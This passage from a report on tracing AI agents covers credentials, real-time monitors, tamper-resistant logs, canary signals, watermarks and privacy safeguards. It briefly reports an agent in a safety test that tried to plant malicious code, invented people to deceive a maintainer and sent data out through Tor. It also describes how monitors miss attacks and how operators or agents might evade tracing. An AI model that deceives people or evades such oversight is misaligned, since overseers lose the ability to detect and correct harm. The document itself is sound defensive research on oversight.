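A missing credential is also weak evidence of bad intent as long as few honest agents have one. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website, 10 of them malicious, and only honest agents have credentials. If 23 of the honest agents have one, roughly the share that Arkose Labs measured, then 977 agents arrive without one, and about 1 per cent of those are malicious. If 940 of the honest agents have one, only 60 arrive without one, and one in six of those is malicious. The website could reasonably look more closely at unidentified agents in the second case, but in the first it would mostly bother honest customers.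 Chan and colleagues likewise point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them.

Even universal enrolment would not cover acts for which nobody checks a credential. Arbel and colleagues suggest that in the home-network story, investigators could follow the signed tokens back to the A-corp and its owner. That would work when the agents dealt with one another or with businesses that checked their tokens. But the defence contractor's access point accepted a default password and did not require a token, so the contractor would have had no signature to show the FBI.

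## Monitoring agents and tracing them after the act

Without a signature to check, investigators in the home-network story would have had to work from what the agents did. Someone might notice an agent's actions as they happen, or reconstruct them later from records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed both approaches as ways to learn who uses agents, where, how and why. The paper focused on agents that a company serves to its users, because that company, usually the vendor, already handles the agent's inputs and outputs.

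### Watching an agent as it works

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or stops anything suspicious. The vendor can check every input and output. A bank or a website can also monitor agents but sees only the requests that reach it, so a bank might see a transfer without the email that prompted it.

A monitor doesn't have to keep records. Chan and colleagues compare such a monitor to a messaging app that automatically deletes abusive messages without storing anyone's chats. Some cloud companies already let business customers use language models without logging, as long as software can still scan for abuse.

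Because a monitor has to decide immediately, it works best with clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending out customer data. It can also look for patterns across agents. A price rise by one shop's agent isn't suspicious, but if twenty shops' agents raise their prices within a minute, they may be colluding. Detecting this requires agent identifiers, so that the monitor can track which agents have been dealing with one another. Chan and colleagues also suggest pausing an agent that makes an unusually large payment until its user confirms it, much as banks freeze an account when they suspect fraud.

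Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* describes a case in which monitoring worked. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute's monitoring detected data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour. The staff knew whose agent it was, whereas Hugging Face, which could watch an intruder just as closely in July, did not know whom to contact.

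Monitoring need not slow an agent much. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a program that checks each call an agent makes to a tool, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to answer. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. However, a program that misses about 6 per cent of similar attacks could still block all 48 by chance, and a real attacker may try something that wasn't in the set. At the same false-alarm rate, a company whose agents made 100,000 harmless calls a day would get 1,200 false alarms daily, and staff would probably start approving the flagged calls without reading them.

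To measure these error rates, someone first has to establish which actions in a sample were really harmful, as *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitor of this kind, points out. A company can't learn the rates just by counting how often its monitor blocks something. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organisations decide in advance how many false alarms and missed incidents they will tolerate, and then count both.

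### Activity logs

A monitor will miss harm that nobody would recognise at the time, such as a hiring agent gradually becoming biased. Activity logs record some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs for later review. Chan and colleagues say both vendors and tool providers should keep them, because each sees something different. The table combines their account with Chocron and colleagues', and some entries are inferences from the two.

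| Party | What it can record | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model's inputs and outputs, the time, the session and the account | What the agent did with the output |
| Operator | Instructions, tool calls, sub-agents and changes to the agent's memory | Much of the effect on other people |
| Tool or website | The requests it received and its replies | The rest of the agent's work, and often who set the task |
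| Cloud company that rents out computers | How much computing power a customer uses | Whether the customer is running agents, unless it looks more closely |

Logs may have to outlast the agent. An agent can finish its task in an hour and cause harm that appears a year later. Its operator can also start a new agent with the old one's memory, in which case an investigator needs both agents' logs.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work of logging. Developers should build software that records tool calls and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers should protect the logs and set up alerts. Whoever runs the orchestrator should keep the records consistent across agents and companies. That last duty may be the hardest, since the orchestrator's operator may have no power over how other companies keep their logs.

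*SARC* (2026) specifies that each log entry should list the whole chain from the principal to the agent that acted. The entry should also record which agent chose the action, which one carried it out and with what tool, what authority the chain had at that moment, and which rules the software checked. If agent A gave agent B a task and B called an outside service, B's entry would name A and A's principal, which a log that recorded only "the agent decided" would omit.

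When a programming agent runs on an engineer's laptop, it may use the engineer's access to the company's cloud account, so the cloud log records the agent's actions as the engineer's. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, points out that agents such as Claude Code and Codex already give each session a number that other programs on the laptop can read, and describes a way to copy that number into Amazon's cloud log. If a storage folder disappeared, the company could then tell whether the engineer or an agent had deleted it, and in which session. The method assumes that agents don't hide what they are, which Steele thinks is generally true.

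### Whether a log is good evidence

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious add-on could overwrite. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines the files that OpenClaw, the software behind most Moltbook agents, leaves on a computer. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw may delete its entry for a sub-agent as soon as the sub-agent finishes, or keep the entry for 60 minutes after creating it. An investigator who arrived the next morning might have to rely on the parent agent's record of the task it assigned and a summary of the result.

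*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, warns that without special protection a forged record looks exactly like a genuine one. The usual protection is a chain of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering one entry breaks its link to the next. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, which is why Aegis also signs its records with a private key. An operator who held the key could still sign a false version, and it could go undetected unless someone else had a copy of the original.

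A log that nobody has altered can still be wrong, because part of it may be the agent's own account of its work. The system in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares that account with independent recordings of the agent's tool messages, typed commands and file changes. This can reveal an action that the agent left out, but not a false reason for an action that it reported.

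Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence. For example, a company might require a person's approval before an agent uses a certain tool, a case that *Auditable Agents* also uses. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell whether the agent broke the rule, however many other entries the log contains.

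Whether a trace is enough also depends on what the investigator wants to know. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) treats the investigator's question as part of tracing an action, because different questions about the same action can have different answers. If an agent paid a refund into the wrong bank account, one auditor might ask which policy led it to pay, and another where it found the account number. The first answer may be in the agent's instructions and the second in an email.

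### The canary protocol

Good logs at both ends still have to be connected, which is the purpose of the canaries that Chocron and colleagues propose.

Suppose a man advertises a bicycle online and starts getting hundreds of messages a day from a bargain-hunting agent that is stuck in a loop. The protocol involves five parties. The man is the victim, and the agent is contacting him for an unknown operator. The vendor hosts the agent's model and logs each call to it. The fifth party is an authority, such as the police or the marketplace's abuse team, which has a working relationship with vendors and makes requests for victims. The protocol has four steps:

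1. **Inject.** The authority puts a canary in a reply to the agent, for instance a made-up order reference such as "BX-49K2-71".
2. **Request.** It notes when the agent received the reply, then sends the canary and a short period around that time to each participating vendor.
3. **Search.** Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that period. The search happens inside the vendor's systems, so the authority doesn't see unrelated conversations.
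4. **Return.** The vendor produces a ranked list of matching sessions. It can warn the account holder or suspend the account itself, or pass the results to the authority for further investigation.

Some agents don't accept messages, so the authority has to guess where the agent will go next, leave a canary there and record when something reads it. If an agent has been working through a company's staff list, for example, the next person on the list could have a marked page ready. If the authority guesses wrong, it gets no evidence, but it doesn't accuse anyone.

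The operator doesn't have to register or cooperate. The vendor does have to keep logs, search them honestly and not warn the operator.

### Exact text and meaning

The order reference is an exact-text canary, which Chocron and colleagues call lexical. It is easy to search for and very unlikely to occur by accident, but ordinary processing can destroy it. A telephone agent's speech recognition may transcribe the code wrongly, or an agent may summarise a long conversation before its model reads it and leave out the code.

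A semantic, or meaning-based, canary is a property of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. A summary may omit the words "I am absolutely furious" but still show that the caller was angry. The vendor finds such properties with a classifier, a program trained to recognise them.

Many callers are angry, so a single signal such as anger can't identify a session. The authority starts with a list of *n* possible signals, secretly picks *k* at random and plants them all. The vendor counts how many of those *k* signals appear in each session and reports the sessions with at least *m*. In the tests on conversations, five signals were picked from a list of 30, which gives 142,506 possible sets.

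A simple calculation shows how the choice of *m* matters. Suppose the classifier finds each planted signal with probability 0.9, and each signal turns up in an unmarked session with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If *p* is the relevant probability, the chance of at least *m* matches is the sum of C(*k*, *i*)·*p*ⁱ·(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *m* to *k*, where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signals from *k*. With five planted signals, this gives:

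| Signals that must match | Marked session found | Unmarked session matches by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

Real signals aren't independent. A web page that looks like a government site in one respect probably does in others, so chance matches may be more common than this table suggests. Chocron and colleagues therefore measured them directly.

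### How well canaries worked

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when they reached the model. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put in a conversation and every random identifier they planted in the replies of a test server. On web pages, the main difficulty was getting the code to the model, because agents often strip a page down before reading it. The eight visible codes that survived best reached the model more than 60 per cent of the time, even when another language model extracted the text.

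They tested meaning-based canaries in three settings. For conversations, a language model wrote 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges on everyday topics, and for each signal, a model rewrote one of the human's turns. For web pages, they used documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For cyber agents, they built an agent that tried to solve fifteen hacking puzzles, and they planted signals in the puzzles' pages. The table gives the results with five signals.

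| Setting | Signals that had to match | Marked sessions recovered | False matches | Unmarked items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Cyber agents | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

Requiring all five signals on web pages reduced false matches to 2.0 per cent but also lowered recovery to 86.3 per cent. An operator who resists tracing lowers recovery, but this also makes the agent somewhat worse at its work.

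The cyber result is the least certain. The method recovered 27 of 28 marked sessions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 82 to 99 per cent. There were only 150 unmarked sessions, so each false match changes the error rate by about 0.7 percentage points. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they chose one of the detector's settings after seeing how different settings performed, which may make the result look better than it would on new data.

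In both the web and the cyber tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, and the researchers did not compare material of equal length. Extra length gives the classifier more data, so it may account for part of the apparent success. The conversation tests used large samples, but the conversations were synthetic, and real people may go off topic or write too little to carry five signals. None of the tests used a vendor's live logs.

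### Why a match is only a lead

Even a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent produces many wrong matches when a vendor has to search a large number of sessions to find one. Suppose 10,000 unmarked sessions were active during the search period, along with the one that contained the canaries. The vendor would expect 10,000 × 0.015 = 150 wrong matches. Even if the search also found the right session, a match picked at random would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being the right one.

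Chocron and colleagues also tested a stricter rule for conversations, in which at least six of nine signals had to match.

| Rule | Wrong candidates among 10,000 | Chance that the right session is on the list | Chance that a given candidate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | About 150 | 96.4% | About 0.6% |
| 6 of 9 | About 20 | 79.0% | About 4% |

The stricter rule makes the list much shorter but omits the right session about one time in five. Web pages would be harder, since a false-match rate of 10.6 per cent would produce 1,060 wrong candidates. The output is a shortlist for people to review, not proof against anyone on it, and Chocron and colleagues present it this way too. A warning to an account holder requires less certainty than a prosecution, and they say that vendors and authorities must set *m* according to how serious the consequences of a false match would be.

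A more precise time would shorten the list. If the authority knows when the agent read the canary to within one minute instead of two, the vendor has about half as many sessions to search. The authority could also repeat the procedure with new signals and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If chance matches were independent, the 150 wrong candidates would fall to about two, and the right account would still match both times in about 93 per cent of cases. Chance matches probably aren't independent, because a long, emotional conversation that matched once by accident is more likely than average to match again.

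In the bicycle case, a reviewer may do better by comparing each candidate's output with the messages the man received, since the vendor's log holds what the model wrote as well as what it read. This could settle the matter quickly if the operator's software sent the text unchanged. It would be less useful for an agent that mostly clicked buttons.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. In the most common kind, the software divides the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word and makes the green words slightly more likely. A detector that knows the lists counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, and 130 would be more than four standard deviations above that. A model fingerprint identifies a model by a signal built into it or by its answers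 to chosen questions.

Both methods can show which model produced a text but not which account used it, because many accounts share the same model. If the man with the bicycle proved that his messages came from a particular company's model, he would know which vendor to ask, but the vendor would still have to find the account. Chocron and colleagues explain that the signal has to go into the agent, whereas a watermark comes out of the model. A canary put into the agent ends up in a log beside an account name.

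A vendor could try giving each account its own watermark. *Auditable Agents* reports a small test of a similar idea, in which four to six agents worked together and each put its own hidden signal in its text. Someone with the keys to these signals could assign 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. With a million accounts, however, the vendor would have to check a message against a million keys. If each check had a one in 10,000 chance of a false match, about 100 wrong accounts would match. An agent's clicks and payments would also carry no watermark.

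### Privately run models

Canaries don't work on an agent whose operator runs the model privately, because no vendor receives them. They can still work on an open model if a hosting company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI runs it for customers, because each call belongs to an account.

The most careful attackers could avoid hosted models, even though these may be more capable and convenient. Hugging Face analysed the July intrusion with a model it ran on its own machines, and a well-equipped attacker could presumably run one too. The attacker would still leave other traces, such as network addresses and payments, so an ordinary investigation might identify them even if a canary could not.

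Chan and colleagues consider two other sources of information about agents that no vendor serves. Companies that rent out computing power can notice very large deployments and could ask the customers running them to show that they monitor their agents. Providers of tools and services could refuse agents that have no identifier. Neither measure would cover a small agent that runs on a home computer and uses websites as a person would. An operator could also combine models from several vendors, and no single vendor would then see enough of the agent's work to recognise a problem.

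These measures have drawbacks. A few companies supply most rented computing power, and Chan and colleagues warn that if those companies monitored all their customers, they would be monitoring much of society. If useful services accepted only agents from approved companies, people might have to use those companies no matter how much the companies recorded. To limit these risks, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools, such as platforms that handle dangerous chemicals, or reducing the liability of operators who adopt the measures voluntarily.

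### From the account to the principal

Even a correct match identifies only an account. A company whose app has 10,000 customers may make every call to the model through a single account. The vendor can then name the company but must rely on it to identify the customer. If a shop hired a contractor to run the agent, the account would probably be the contractor's. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues note that some online accounts can be traced only to a pseudonym.

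The account holder may also have been a victim. A thief may have used a stolen login, or hidden instructions on a web page may have taken over the account holder's agent. Chocron and colleagues say that in the second case the operator's account remains responsible for the session, although an outside attacker was the immediate cause of the harm. That seems reasonable for stopping the agent, since the account holder can switch it off, but it is much less reasonable as a basis for punishment. A delegation credential, if the agent had one, could help investigators trace the principal from the account.

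A match doesn't prove that an agent acted. If a person had been writing to the man with the bicycle and pasted his reply into a chatbot to ask how to answer it, the vendor would find the canary in that session too. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer would have to look at the rest of the session, for example to see whether the model was sending messages itself.

### Retention, search powers and privacy

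A vendor can search only the logs it has kept. Chan and colleagues report that vendors increasingly offer business customers models without logging, and that Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. OpenAI linked its agents to the July attack four days after Hugging Face announced it. If every vendor deleted its logs after three days, a victim who took a week to work out what had happened might find that the relevant logs were gone.

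Canaries reduce the need for old logs when the agent is still active. The authority chooses when to plant the signal, so the vendor can search for it within hours. When the agent has already stopped, only older logs will help. Any long passage the agent read, such as an old email from the victim, can then serve as a canary if it is unique among the sessions searched.

A government could abuse the same power by putting an unusual sentence on an opposition party's website, then asking vendors which accounts had an AI read it. The software can't distinguish this request from a legitimate one. Chocron and colleagues would therefore have vendors accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and record them for audit. They would also keep each request secret from the operator, which makes sense during an investigation, but people can't challenge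 a search they never learn about.

False matches make this worse, because a reviewer may have to read the conversations of everyone on the shortlist. If vendors ran 1,000 searches a year and each search produced 20 wrong candidates, reviewers would look at 20,000 unrelated sessions. With 150 per search, they would look at 150,000.

Chan and colleagues propose limiting how much detail people can see and how many records they can get. A regulator that wants to know how many agents trade shares needs only totals. An investigator might get records with the names removed, and receive a name only after showing a compelling need or persuading an independent adjudicator. In a canary search, reviewers could first see the matching passages without the accounts, discard most of them, and ask for a name only when one session clearly fitted. Companies can also collect less data. The monitor in *Persona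 Guardrail*, for instance, leaves the text of prompts and replies out of its routine statistics.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Flanagan also asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do more and more of what people used to do themselves, a log of someone's agent may become nearly as revealing as a log of that person's life.

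It therefore seems sensible to keep customers' conversations only briefly and give authorities a quick way to have particular sessions preserved, although some acts that came to light months later would then go untraced. The argument for short retention is much weaker for a developer's own training and test runs, which usually contain far less about customers. OpenAI discovered the breach of the Australian Medicare portal only because it could still review runs from weeks before, and it could have kept those runs for years with little effect on anyone's privacy.
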